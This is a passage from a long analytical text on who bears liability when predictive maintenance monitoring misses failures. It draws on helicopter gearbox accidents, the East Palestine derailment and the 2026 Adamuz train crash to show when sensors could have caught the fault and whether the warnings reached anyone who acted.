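Foley advises customers to negotiate a higher liability cap, an exception for foreseeable production losses, and a performance warranty that separates missed failures from false alarms, and to agree in advance on who is responsible for data quality. Even a well-drafted warranty would be hard to enforce in court. If a vendor promises to catch 90% of failures and a plant has four in a year, one miss is almost no evidence that the vendor broke its promise. The simplest solution is for the vendor to pay a fixed sum for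 every miss, whether or not the model was defective.

Augury, which monitors factory machines through vibration and other signals, has offered a guarantee that pays toward repairs when a covered machine fails from a fault its system should have caught. The insurer backing it, HSB, began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded.

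Such a guarantee suits pumps and fans. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 machines, of which 2% fail each year, and the system misses a tenth of those failures. If each of the four missed failures costs $30,000 to repair, the insurer pays $120,000 a year, or $60 per machine, and after a few years it knows whether its estimate was right. Helicopter gearbox failures are too rare and too expensive for an insurer to check its price this way. A guarantee for repairs also leaves out lost production, which is often the larger loss. Neither company seems to publish how often the guarantee has paid, so we know that an insurer will back some forecasts, but not how good they are.

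### Claims against helicopter makers

The maker's liability has come up most directly after helicopter accidents. In April 2016, an Airbus Helicopters H225 crashed near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. A gear in its main gearbox had broken from fatigue, and the monitoring system gave no warning. Regulators grounded the type for months, and oil companies were reluctant to fly in it again.

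Era Group, a Houston company that owned several H225s, sued Airbus Helicopters in Texas in November 2016, alleging breach of contract and fraud in the sale of the helicopters. Airbus settled in July 2018 for $42 million. The case fits the pattern in *East River* because Era had not lost a helicopter in the crash and relied on what the maker had promised rather than on product liability. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the gearbox or its monitoring was defective. The outcome of claims by the victims' families is less clear, and makers usually settle such claims confidentially.

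A 2009 crash off Newfoundland led to a claim closer to failure to warn. A Sikorsky S-92 lost its gearbox oil after titanium mounting studs broke, and 17 of the 18 people on board died. Similar studs had broken on another S-92 in Australia the year before, and Sikorsky had told operators to replace them within a year or 1,250 flight hours. The helicopter crashed before that deadline. Families sued Sikorsky, which settled on undisclosed terms. Neither accident involved a learned model. But the S-92 claim resembles a dispute over an alarm threshold, because the maker knew about the fault and had judged how long replacing the studs could safely wait.

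### How liability moves the threshold

Liability also affects how willing a system is to warn. The earlier rule for when a check is worth making, $p > C/L$, counts everyone's costs, but whoever sets the threshold has a reason to count only its own. Let $c$ be what a warning costs that party and $b$ what a miss costs it. It does best to warn when

$$pb > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{b}.$$

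In the earlier example, a check costs $2,000 and a failure costs $10 million, so the right threshold for a warning is a failure probability of 0.0002. If an engine maker sells maintenance at a fixed price per flight hour, it pays for every check. If it also bears only $1 million of the loss from a failure, it will warn only when the probability is above 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.002, ten times the right threshold.

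Suppose 1,000 bearings each have a 0.1% chance of failing. Checking them all would cost the maker $2 million. Leaving them alone leads to one failure on average, which costs $10 million, of which the maker pays $1 million. The maker therefore saves $1 million on average by staying silent, while everyone else loses $9 million.

| Costs borne by the party that sets the threshold | Warns above | Compared with the right threshold |
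|---|---|---|
| Whole check, whole loss | 0.0002 | Correct |
| Whole check, $1 million of the loss | 0.002 | 10 times too high |
| Whole check, loss capped at a $50,000 subscription | 0.04 | 200 times too high |
| A tenth of the check, a tenth of the loss | 0.0002 | Correct |
| $100 per warning, whole loss | 0.00001 | 20 times too low |

The table shows the problem with capping liability at subscription fees. A maker with that cap that also pays for the checks would not warn about a bearing with a 3% chance of failing. In practice, a maker that misses failures also loses customers, which raises $b$, and engineers do not usually choose thresholds by calculating their employer's liability. Even so, the cap clearly pushes the maker to give fewer warnings.

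The fourth row shows that the maker does not have to bear the whole loss. The threshold is right whenever the maker bears the same share of the cost of checks as of the loss from failures. A contract could achieve this by making the maker pay a tenth of the bill for checks that find nothing and a tenth of the loss from each miss.

### False alarms and makers that leave the market

Operators and makers who oppose strict liability reply that it would produce too many warnings. The last row of the table supports them. A maker that bears the whole loss and pays only $100 in support costs for each warning would flag a bearing with a one in 50,000 chance of failing. The operator would then spend $2,000 on a check to avoid an expected loss of $200. If this happened across a whole fleet, staff would have good reason to stop taking the warnings seriously.

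This is a good objection to making the maker pay for everything, but the maker could still pay for some things. One solution is for the maker to supply the probability of failure and answer for its accuracy and for any blind spots the maker knew about, while the operator chooses the threshold and answers for that choice. The maker would then gain nothing by exaggerating the probability, because it would answer for overestimates too. But nobody can verify a probability of one in 5,000 without a great many records, so this works best for common machines and for makers that pool their customers' data.

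Opponents also say that makers would stop selling if they were liable. US makers of small aircraft shipped about 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna stopped building piston-engined aircraft in 1986, blaming the cost of lawsuits. In 1994, Congress barred most claims over parts more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. Liability was probably not the only cause of the decline, since fuel prices, a recession and a large stock of used aircraft also hurt sales. But the episode shows a real risk that small makers would withdraw, because a single claim against them could exceed the value of the company.

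*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, used the same law to test what happens when makers stop being liable. It found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14% for the aircraft that the law exempted, and that owners flew somewhat less and took more precautions. This is evidence against moving the whole loss from operators to makers, because an operator that expects the maker to pay may take less care. However, the evidence comes from private pilots, who could no longer count on compensation if they were hurt. An airline whose losses were covered by the maker would still have to worry about its regulator, passengers and reputation.

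Makers may respond to liability by continuing to sell the system but adding a clause that customers must not rely on the forecast for safety, which is less visible than leaving the market. Regulators could discourage this by refusing maintenance credit for any system whose maker will not guarantee a stated rate of missed failures. An airline could still buy the system to reduce delays, but it would have to keep doing the inspections that the forecast could otherwise replace.

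## Can the monitoring see the failure? Helicopter gearbox accidents

Whether the operator or the maker should answer for a missed failure depends partly on whether the monitoring system could have sensed the fault. If it could not, the earlier decision to rely on the system for that fault is the one to question. The best evidence comes from helicopter gearboxes. Their monitoring systems used fixed thresholds, but in one case analysts later ran a machine-learning model on the same data.

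A helicopter's main gearbox holds and drives the main rotor, and if it breaks up, the crew can do nothing. In the Super Puma family, built by Eurocopter (now Airbus Helicopters), the gearbox slows the engines' 23,000 turns a minute to about 265 at the rotor. The last reduction happens in the epicyclic module, where eight "planet" gears roll around a central gear inside a fixed toothed ring. Each planet gear turns on its own set of rollers, which run directly on the inside of the gear, so a crack that starts as bearing damage can grow outwards and split the gear.

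### Vibration and metal chips

A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) checks for gearbox faults in two ways. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes both for G-REDL, a helicopter with 18 vibration sensors. One way is to analyse vibration. The software uses a tachometer and the known gear ratios to calculate the speed of each shaft, then divides the vibration signal into single turns and averages many of them. Anything that repeats on every turn, such as the knock of a damaged tooth, remains after averaging. Random noise falls by a factor equal to the square root of the number of turns, so averaging 100 turns cuts it to a tenth.

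The software then reduces the signal to condition indicators, which are numbers that measure things such as how strongly the gear teeth vibrate as they mesh. Some indicators have amber and red thresholds. Engineers are supposed to watch the component's other indicators when one crosses amber, and to investigate immediately when one crosses red. They set the thresholds from fleet statistics and adjust them as they learn which alerts were false.

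This works less well for bearings. Their vibration is not synchronised with the shaft, so the software cannot average it in the same way, and it fades quickly with distance. The HUMS supplier warned in its training notes that a sensor more than one bearing diameter away was less likely to pick up a useful signal. Planet bearings are even harder to monitor because they travel around the gearbox, so the path from bearing to sensor keeps changing. On G-REDL, only 18 of the 98 indicators for the epicyclic module had thresholds, and none of the 18 was for a bearing. A bearing indicator could rise for weeks without causing an alert, and the rise would go unnoticed unless someone happened to look at the graph.

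The manufacturer relied mainly on metal debris to detect wear in planet bearings. A worn bearing usually sheds flakes of steel, and the oil carries some of them past a magnetic chip detector, which is a magnet with a small gap between two electrical contacts. On G-REDL, a chip about 2.3 mm long, or a pile of smaller ones, had to bridge the gap for 15 seconds before the system recorded a warning. Warnings from the epicyclic module went to a data card and not to the cockpit, and ground staff usually read the card once a day. Mechanics also looked at the detector every 25 flying hours.

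Certification tests had shown that a slowly wearing bearing would shed enough chips for mechanics to find them in time. The tests did not show whether mechanics would catch a bearing that cracked without shedding many chips.

### The particle on G-REDL

Bond Offshore Helicopters flew G-REDL between Aberdeen and oil platforms in the North Sea. On 24 March 2009, the helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) recorded 667 chip warnings from the epicyclic module, and nobody saw them. The data card had not closed down properly, perhaps because it was full, so the ground computer showed no alerts.

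The first flights on 25 March produced 76 more warnings. This time an alert appeared, but G-REDL had already left on its next trip. When it returned, mechanics checked the gearbox detectors and found nothing. The next data card showed another 94 warnings, so an engineer took out the epicyclic detector again and found a sliver of metal 2.88 mm long and 0.8 mm wide. The investigators could not explain why there had been so many warnings for one particle.

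After the discovery, Bond's engineers planned to replace the gearbox with one from another helicopter. They had also noticed an odd vibration trend in a different part of the gearbox, later traced to a software fault, and they phoned the manufacturer's HUMS specialists about it. Accounts of the call differ. Bond's engineer said the specialist knew that the particle came from the epicyclic detector, but the specialist understood that several particles had turned up in the main module below it, and passed this on to a gearbox expert. Bond and the manufacturer had a standard form for HUMS questions, which would have left a written record, but nobody used it.

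At 17:23 the manufacturer emailed Bond, advising it to use a general task card to classify the debris and, if there was less than 50 mm², to check a nut on the rotor brake. If nothing was abnormal, the manufacturer wrote, there was "no need to ground the aircraft".

The task card described the types of particle in words, without pictures. The engineers decided that theirs was silver or cadmium plating, which the card called unimportant. They also thought it could have come from Bond's replacement of the rotor head on 1 March, because such work had left particles in other helicopters. They cancelled the gearbox replacement. After the accident, an electron microscope showed that the particle was gear steel from the bearing surface of the planet gear that broke.

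The engineers returned the helicopter to service with a plan to inspect the epicyclic and main detectors at every shutdown for the next 25 flying hours. They carried out these inspections until the day of the accident and found no more particles. HUMS recorded no more chip warnings.

On 1 April, 36 flying hours after the particle was found, G-REDL was bringing 14 oil workers back from the Miller platform. HUMS recorded a new chip warning about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but on this model the pilots could not see it. Seconds before the oil warning, the co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable. A piece of the broken gear had jammed in the epicyclic module and split its casing, and the rotor came off about 20 seconds later. All 16 people on board died.

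### If the engineers had recognised the steel

The helicopter might have been lost even if nobody had mistaken the particle for plating. The particle covered about 2.3 mm², less than a twentieth of the 50 mm² limit. Under the task card, a steel particle of that size required close monitoring over 25 flying hours. G-REDL got much the same monitoring anyway, but the monitoring revealed nothing.

A different omission probably mattered more. The maintenance manual's procedure for a particle on the epicyclic detector was to remove the whole epicyclic module and check a ring of magnets underneath it. Bond's engineers relied on the manufacturer's email instead of consulting that page. The manufacturer's experts believed Bond had already followed the manual.

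Eurocopter had added the magnets to keep debris from damaging the lower part of the gearbox, but the magnets also held back chips that the main detector might otherwise have caught. Only part of the oil flowed past the epicyclic detector. Jarvis and Sleight thought that opening the module might have revealed more particles on the magnets. Nobody can check, because the break-up of the gearbox destroyed most of the plate that held the magnets.

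The system sensed the fault on 25 March, and a person could have followed it up. The gear continued to crack for about 36 more flying hours, and the engineers saw no further sign of it. They took the lack of new particles as evidence that the gearbox was sound, but this evidence was weak because the detector was poorly placed to catch particles.

### A learned model on the same data

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had been paying GE Aviation to improve the analysis of HUMS data. GE used an anomaly detector that looked at many indicators at once, so engineers did not need a separate threshold for each. In trials with working helicopters, it found faults that the usual analysis missed. The accident investigators asked GE to run it on G-REDL's records. It found no anomaly related to the failed gear, whose data was well within the range of the healthy fleet.

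This is the closest any of these investigations came to testing a learned model on a real missed failure. The result supports the view that better software cannot make up for a signal the sensors do not pick up, but it doesn't settle the question, because GE's model worked from condition indicators instead of the raw vibration, and some of those indicators were wrong. The software had used incorrect speed ratios for the epicyclic bearings, which invalidated the indicators meant to recognise patterns of bearing damage.

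Eurocopter's designers went back to the raw data and calculated two new indicators that had risen during G-REDL's last weeks. They interpreted the rise as general wear of the fixed ring gear and said they would not have recommended any maintenance. With only one failed gear to learn from, nobody could have shown that the rise meant a crack, though someone could argue that a better model would have treated it as a warning. The results were more discouraging in the review of other Super Pumas with flaking on the same bearing surface. Up to August 2010, the vibration data had not changed in any of them, and engineers had removed every one of those gears because of metal debris.

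### LN-OJF

On 29 April 2016, the helicopter LN-OJF crashed near Turøy, killing all 13 people on board. It was an EC225 (also sold as the H225), a more powerful version of the Super Puma with the same design of planet gear. It was bringing oil workers back from the Gullfaks B platform when its main rotor came off in level flight. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) traced the accident to another broken planet gear.

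This helicopter's monitoring should have been better than G-REDL's. Regulators had ordered operators to remove the magnets in 2009, and on the EC225 a chip on the epicyclic detector would set off a warning in the cockpit. The operator, CHC Helikopter Service, installed the gearbox in January 2016. Its mechanics then inspected the detectors six times, most recently 15 flying hours before the accident, and found no particles. The vibration data showed no abnormal trend either. According to the AIBN, CHC's maintenance did not contribute to the failure.

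The crack began at a microscopic pit in the bearing surface. It spread under the surface, shedding few flakes, and then turned towards the gear teeth. The detectors were also less effective than anyone had assumed when regulators certified the helicopter. In a test after the G-REDL accident, they caught only 12% of the debris from a damaged planet gear.

If each chip independently has a 12% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ chips is

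$$1 - 0.88^n.$$

With 50 chips the chance is over 99%, with 18 it is 90%, and with five it is 47%. A bearing that flakes heavily will therefore almost certainly be noticed, but one that cracks with little flaking may not be. Real chips vary in size, and a small one may stick to the detector without bridging the gap, so nobody knows about it until the next inspection.

Some of LN-OJF's debris had stayed on board. Investigators found several particles in the oil cooler, which trapped the larger ones before they could reach the oil filter. The cooler had its own magnetic plug, but it was not connected to any warning, and mechanics checked it only when they changed the oil, typically every 800 flying hours.

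The detectors had caught gear damage no larger than LN-OJF's. The AIBN lists about 28 mm² of flaking on LN-OJF's gear, the same area as on a planet gear that engineers removed from another Super Puma in 2011 after finding chips. Only about half of LN-OJF's gear was recovered, so the true area may have been larger. It seems the system could sometimes detect damage of this size, depending partly on where the chips went.

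### Could people have found the crack instead?

Nobody can look at a planet gear without taking the epicyclic module apart, which normally happened only when the gearbox was overhauled, every 2,000 flying hours. The best argument for keeping railway inspectors, that they can see faults the instruments cannot sense, therefore does not apply to these gears in the same way.

Airbus Helicopters took LN-OJF's gearbox apart after it fell off a truck in Australia in 2015, and found no damage to the gears or bearings before CHC installed it. The AIBN therefore concluded that the cracks in the gear developed within at most 260 flying hours. Even if a crack lasted the full 260 hours, an overhaul every 2,000 hours would have only a 260 / 2,000 = 13% chance of falling within that time. The person inspecting the gear might also miss a microscopic pit or a crack below the surface.

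Opening the gearbox every 100 hours would improve the chance of finding the damage, but each opening could let in the kind of debris that starts it. The AIBN therefore recommended a rule that no failure inside the main gearbox should be able to cause a catastrophe. It reasoned that engineers might not be able to design a warning system that was effective enough and gave enough time. For a fault like this one, whether the helicopter can survive an undetected failure matters more than whether operators rely on a forecast or an inspector.

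### The 2012 ditchings

Vibration monitoring did pick up a different gearbox fault. In May and October 2012, two EC225s came down in the North Sea, one off Aberdeen and the other off Shetland. In both, a vertical shaft that turned with the bevel gear and drove the oil pumps had cracked all the way round. The gearbox lost its normal oil supply, and each crew switched on an emergency system. A false warning then indicated that this system had failed too. The crews were instructed to land immediately in that case, so they ditched. All 33 people on board survived.

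The bevel gear stays in one place and turns in time with its shaft, so averaging its vibration signal over many turns works well. One of the gear's condition indicators rose before each ditching, but the rise began only a few flying hours before the shaft failed.

A few hours' warning can be enough if someone sees the data in time. In 2009, Bond staff normally read G-REDL's card once a day, and on 24 March the helicopter's rotors turned for more than ten hours. A crack in the shaft could have started to show in the data and then broken the shaft between two readings. After the first ditching, European regulators made operators check the vibration data much more often. When the EC225 returned to normal service in 2013, the changes included a system to warn the crew of a cracking shaft during flight. Airbus Helicopters also modified the shaft, including the one in the gearbox later fitted to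 LN-OJF.

The 2012 cases show that HUMS should be assessed for each type of failure rather than for the gearbox as a whole. On the same type of helicopter, it could sense a crack in the bevel gear's shaft but not one in a planet gear. A regulator that grants a maintenance credit for "gearbox monitoring" could easily overlook that difference unless it considers each failure separately, as MSG-3 does for airliners.

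### What people concluded from the lack of warnings

Neither investigation board assigns blame, but their reports help separate the limits of the sensors from the conclusions people drew. An older accident is the clearest example of people drawing the wrong conclusion. In 1980, a Puma crashed in Brunei after a planet gear broke up, killing all 12 people on board. Jarvis and Sleight recount that debris had been building up on the magnetic plug and oil filter for six weeks, but staff had misread the permitted amount because they did not know the metric unit. The monitoring had detected the fault, as it did on an S-92 in the North Sea in 2016. CHC's mechanics, by contrast, received no warning.

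Airbus Helicopters and the regulators had assumed that a damaged planet bearing would flake and shed chips well before the gear broke. They had other information about planet gears. For years, workshops had removed gears with damage that nobody studied in detail. Heli-One, a Norwegian repair company, scrapped 450 planet gears between 2005 and 2016 for damage to the outer bearing surface, mostly dents and corrosion. The type of gear that broke on both helicopters, with bearings from the German supplier FAG, had never reached its intended life of 4,400 flying hours on an EC225. As far as the AIBN could find out, Airbus Helicopters did not cut open any of the planet gears scrapped at overhaul between the two accidents.

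In December 2015, a chip alarm went off in flight on an EC225 belonging to the Angolan operator Sonair, and engineers removed a flaking planet gear. A laboratory examined the gear in October 2016, nearly six months after LN-OJF crashed, and found cracks beneath the surface. British investigators had recommended in 2011 that the manufacturer examine rejected parts until it understood the full nature of any defect. The AIBN made much the same recommendation to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2018.

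EASA defended its record in *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, a statement it published on the same day as the Norwegian report. The agency said its decisions after G-REDL were justified by what it knew then. The part of G-REDL's gear where the crack began had never been found, and nobody had identified a microscopic pit as the starting point.

That defence is reasonable for the pit but weaker for the chips. Eurocopter told operators in July 2009 that a growing fatigue crack produces few particles and develops faster than surface wear. The British report in 2011 added that G-REDL's detectors had caught a single particle before its last flight, and that any flaking could have covered at most about a quarter of the gear's bearing surface. The company and the agency did not know how the next gear would crack, but they had good reason to doubt that enough chips would appear in time.

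An operator that checks its detectors on schedule and finds them clean cannot be expected to know that they catch 12% of the debris. The manufacturer ran the tests, collected fleet records and had access to the rejected gears, and the regulator could have asked for all three. The case for holding the operator answerable is stronger for G-REDL, where Bond's engineers had instructions in the manual to open the module.

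### What changed

After G-REDL, operators had to remove the ring of magnets and check the epicyclic chip detector more often. Eurocopter also replaced its written descriptions of particles with a guide with colour pictures. These measures dealt with the mistakes made on 25 March 2009, but still depended on the gear shedding chips that the detector could catch.

The changes after LN-OJF went further. According to the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, a review of the accident and its lessons, operators must now fit a magnetic plug that collects particles before the oil reaches the cooler, replace certain planet gears, keep to shorter life limits, and repeatedly inspect the detectors, oil filter and cooler. Pilots may no longer burn particles off the detectors in flight, which clears harmless metal fuzz but could also destroy evidence. The US ban on flying the two models lasted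 from 2016 to 2021.

EASA also changed its rules for new designs. Large helicopters already needed chip detectors, but nobody had to show how well they worked. Manufacturers must now show that the detectors can capture the sizes and amounts of debris that might occur in service. They must also take account of rolling contact fatigue, the process that cracked LN-OJF's gear. EASA funded a study of safer gearbox designs, which found that a second path for the load and other measures could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but with some added weight and some loss of reliability.

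Makers of learned maintenance models rarely have to pass an equivalent test. Before anyone evaluated how well the model interprets sensor data, the test would measure how much of the evidence of a given fault reaches the sensors. A maker could run it without waiting for rare accidents, by damaging a part on a test rig and measuring what the sensors pick up, as Eurocopter did after G-REDL.

### The flights that did not fail

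Accident reports cannot show how often monitoring prevents an accident, because they cover only flights that had accidents. The AIBN's records give some of the missing information. They include nine known cases of flaking on the outer bearing surface of a Super Puma's planet gear between 2001 and 2016, including the two accidents. Chip detectors led engineers to six of the other seven, and a workshop found the remaining one during an overhaul.

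Excluding the overhaul case, the monitoring and the people who used it stopped six of eight failures. With so few cases, the true share of failures that get through could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Even that range may be wrong, because workshops threw away some rejected gears without reporting them. The record does at least show that chip detection was of some use. Britain has required vibration monitoring on larger passenger helicopters since 1999, and GE's engineers credit it with significantly improving safety, but nobody can count the gearbox failures it prevented.

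Hindsight also distorts the story of the particle, because a reader of the G-REDL report knows from the first page that the gear is about to break. The engineers in Aberdeen had one small particle and a recent rotor head replacement, and they knew that such replacements left harmless particles behind. Judging how reasonable they were requires knowing how many similar particles Bond had found before, and how many came from a failing gear. The report gives neither number. In 2010, the year after the accident, Bond found particles seven times and had the gearbox removed for repair each time. The company had become more cautious, but nobody can tell how many of those removals prevented an accident without knowing what the workshops found inside.

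## Does a recorded sign of failure reach someone who acts?

CHC's mechanics had no sign that LN-OJF's gear was cracking. In one other helicopter accident and two train accidents, instruments recorded evidence of the fault between 25 minutes and a day beforehand, and the equipment kept running. All three systems used fixed thresholds rather than machine learning, but a learned model's warnings also have to reach someone who understands them and can stop the machine.

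### A graph that looked wrong

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92 registered G-WNSR, with 11 people on board, spun out of control as it landed on the West Franklin gas platform in the North Sea. A helicopter's tail rotor keeps its body from spinning in the opposite direction to the main rotor, and the pilot points the nose left or right by changing the angle of the tail rotor's blades. A bearing on the shaft that changes this angle had failed and damaged the mechanism that moves the shaft.

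The day before the accident, the health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) on a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter recorded vibration readings from a failing bearing that repeatedly exceeded their thresholds. *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, traces what happened to those readings.

The operator, CHC Scotia, had the helicopter in its Aberdeen hangar overnight for maintenance that included a HUMS download. Earlier that evening, the police had called the engineer who would do the work, "Engineer A", to his home because someone had tried to break into his garage. He was visibly upset at home, but he returned to work after an hour and said little, and his colleagues assumed the matter was over. His supervisor then assigned him to work on G-WNSR.

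Engineer A loaded the data onto a ground computer, and the main diagnostic tool showed nothing abnormal. He then opened an extra tool that plots the vibration energy of the tail gearbox's bearings, with a red line marking the alert threshold. He was used to seeing the line near the top of the graph, with the readings below it, but this time the line was near the bottom. Although he had never seen a reading above the threshold, he knew from his training that the software rescales the graph to fit all the data, so a low line could mean that some readings were far above it.

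Engineer A showed the graph to a colleague, and they agreed that it probably indicated a reading over the threshold. When they couldn't zoom in to see how far over, they began to suspect a software glitch. Engineer A decided to tell his supervisor before signing the helicopter off. He left to finish the hands-on maintenance and returned at about 23:45 to complete the paperwork, but he forgot about the graph and released G-WNSR to fly.

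In the morning the helicopter flew to the Elgin platform, and HUMS recorded more readings over the threshold on the way. Neither the pilots nor the mechanics could read the data until the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. As G-WNSR lifted off from Elgin for the short flight to West Franklin, it swung 45 degrees to the right. The commander put it down, tried again and found the controls normal. The pilots thought it very strange but blamed the wind. Five minutes later, about four feet above the West Franklin deck, the helicopter swung right again and the pedals had no effect. The commander forced it down, and it turned through about 180 degrees and stopped near the edge, but nobody was hurt.

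Engineer A remembered the graph that afternoon, on his way to a meeting about the accident, and told his managers at once. CHC reported the accident to the Civil Aviation Authority the same day, but the AAIB learned of it from the media eight days later.

The AAIB named the limits of human performance and the design of the ground software as contributory factors. The software also had an undocumented fault in how it let staff view data, and staff did not always use the method in the manufacturer's guide. Engineer A noticed the sign, suspected the right explanation and asked a colleague, so the miss was not simply a forgetful engineer's mistake. The software showed him a picture to interpret when it could have displayed a sentence such as "bearing energy is above the limit". After that, following up the warning depended on his memory during a shift full of other work.

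### The argument over telling the pilots

Sikorsky responded with better diagnostic software, a clearer interface, tighter control of the bearings and their grease, and temperature monitoring in service. The AAIB recommended that EASA require near real-time analysis of vibration data, with pilots able to see any reading over a threshold at least before take-off and after landing.

EASA declined to require cockpit alerts, though its new guidance, published in December 2024, allows them. In its reply, which is in the AAIB's record of the recommendations and responses, *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, EASA argued that it is very hard to prove a vibration monitoring system reliable enough for pilots to land immediately when it gives an alert, since a false alarm over the sea could itself cause an accident. A working group of EASA and large-helicopter manufacturers had judged alerts before take-off or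 after landing unjustified and "potentially counterproductive".

The AAIB rated EASA's reply "Not Adequate". It accepted that alerts in flight were difficult, and said it had deliberately limited the minimum requirement to times when the helicopter was on the ground or a deck. The AAIB has the better argument in the case of G-WNSR, which already had the morning's bad readings in its memory while it stood on the Elgin platform. A warning there would probably have kept it on the deck. A false alarm on a platform would strand passengers a long way from a mechanic, which is expensive but far less dangerous than a needless ditching. EASA gave no estimate in its reply of how often such false alarms would happen.

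The AAIB also asked for research into collecting vibration data more often. EASA answered in December 2025 that modern systems need only a few minutes to take a full set of measurements, but that the helicopter has to fly steadily during that time. The AAIB accepted that answer. More frequent measurement would not have saved G-WNSR, whose system had recorded the fault on two consecutive days.

### Three detectors before East Palestine

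Norfolk Southern's train 32N was crossing eastern Ohio on the evening of 3 February 2023 when a wheel bearing on its 23rd car overheated. US railroads check for overheating with hot bearing detectors, infrared sensors beside the track that measure each bearing's temperature as it passes and subtract the outside air temperature. The train passed three of these detectors.

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing's temperature above the outside air | What followed |
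|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | | 38 °F | No alert |
| Salem | about 11 miles | 103 °F | Low-priority alert to a railroad office |
| East Palestine | about 19 miles | 253 °F | Alarm to the crew |

Norfolk Southern's rules required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was 170 °F hotter than the outside air, and to remove the car from the train if the difference exceeded 200 °F. Another rule covered a difference of 115 °F between the two bearings on an axle. The Salem reading reached none of these limits. It produced an alert at the railroad's monitoring desk in Atlanta, where a single analyst was covering detectors across the whole network, according to accounts of the inquiry. Nobody called the crew, and the procedures did not require the analyst to do so for a low-priority alert.

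The crew got no warning until the train reached East Palestine, when the axle was about to fail, according to the NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024). The crew began to slow the train, but 38 cars derailed, 11 of them tank cars carrying hazardous materials.

The detectors were working, but they measured the wrong place. A failing bearing heats up at its rollers and the surfaces they run on, inside a steel ring. The heat takes time to reach the outside of the ring, and the sensor measures only part of that outer surface for an instant as the train passes. Security footage from Salem appears to show fire or sparks under a car of this train at about the time the detector there recorded 103 °F. An axle doesn't break from heat until its steel is many hundreds of degrees hotter than that. The 170 °F threshold therefore applied to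 a reading that lagged behind the temperature inside the bearing and was much lower.

The readings still contained more information than the alarm rules used. Between Sebring and Salem the bearing warmed by 65 °F in 11 miles, or about 6 °F a mile. If that had continued in a straight line for the 19 miles to the next detector, the reading there would have been

$$103 + 19 \times 6 = 217\ ^\circ\text{F},$$

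which is above both of the railroad's temperature limits. Anyone who did this sum at Salem would have expected the bearing to pass 170 °F well before another sensor could measure it. At the train's speed of about 47 miles an hour, there were roughly 25 minutes left in which to call the crew.

Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, however. Some sound bearings warm up and cool down again, for instance after hard braking, so a railroad that stopped trains for every one would make many needless stops. Nobody seems to have published how often sound bearings rise by 65 °F between two detectors, so it is hard to say how many of these stops a trend rule would have caused. The railroads evidently thought a rule worth trying, because a month after the derailment their trade association announced work on common rules for trends. It also announced a shared threshold of 170 °F and a target average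 spacing of 15 miles between detectors on important routes. A detector 15 miles after Salem would have given this crew about five more minutes.

The safety board blamed the railroad's operating procedures, the distance between detectors and the difficulty of measuring a bearing's internal temperature. It sent recommendations to the FRA, the railroads' trade association and Norfolk Southern, among others, and urged the FRA to study how well trackside detectors find failing bearings and to regulate how railroads use them. The FRA had already issued a nonbinding safety advisory in March 2023 that asked railroads to review their thresholds and procedures. No federal rule on thresholds appears to have followed by late 2026, so any limits depend on Congress and on the railroads' own promises.

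### Twenty-two hours at Adamuz

On 18 January 2026, a high-speed train run by the private company Iryo derailed at Adamuz, near Córdoba in southern Spain, on its way from Málaga to Madrid. An oncoming Alvia train run by the state operator Renfe hit it, and forty-six people died.

Once the derailment began, the collision happened too fast for anyone to prevent it, so any useful warning had to come before the Iryo train reached the broken rail. According to the train recorder and signalling data that CIAF (2026), then Spain's railway accident commission, published in March, the first symptom came at 19:43:29, when the Iryo train lost electrical power at 205 km/h. At 19:43:38, damage to a set of points turned the Alvia's signal red, and the signalling system automatically applied the Alvia's emergency brake. The Alvia's recorder stopped six seconds later, at 204 km/h.

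There was a warning of sorts. The Madrid–Seville line, like most main lines, uses track circuits to locate trains. Equipment beside the track sends a weak electric signal along the two rails of a section, and a receiver measures its voltage. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the voltage at the receiver collapses, and the signalling treats the section as occupied. A broken rail can also interrupt the signal. If the voltage then falls far enough, the signalling treats the empty section as occupied, and trains have to stop until someone finds out why.

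At 21:47 on 17 January, just after a Renfe train had passed, the voltage in the section at Adamuz dropped from 2.182 to 1.540 volts. Sáiz-Pardo (2026) reports in *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* that investigators found the voltage stayed at that level until the accident about 22 hours later, and that 47 trains crossed the section in the meantime. They found impact marks on the wheels of several of those trains. The fastenings hold the ends of a broken rail in place at first, but each train loosens them further. According to the police account from April, one of 19 drivers who had crossed the section had felt a jolt.

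Newspapers have reported two different thresholds for the alert. The police put it at 0.78 volts, a figure that also appears in The Olive Press (2026). Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident* reports a statement from Adif, the state company that runs the track, that a section counts as occupied below 1 volt. Both figures could be correct, because receivers often use one level to declare a section occupied and a higher one to declare it clear again, but the published accounts do not confirm this. The voltage reached neither threshold. It had fallen by 29%, and it would have had to fall by 54% to reach Adif's figure or 64% to reach the one from the police.

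### Recorded, but not detectable

The Civil Guard, the police force investigating the accident, has described the maintenance-aid system, SAM, and the line's signalling in two ways that seem to conflict. In April it wrote that SAM had "passively" recorded a change compatible with a broken rail, but that the signalling was not set up to raise an alert because such alerts were unreliable. According to Alba (2026), in *La Guardia Civil señala que Adif sabía desde 1992*, a Civil Guard report dated 24 November concluded that the line's configuration made it impossible to detect a break in the outer rail, the one that broke.

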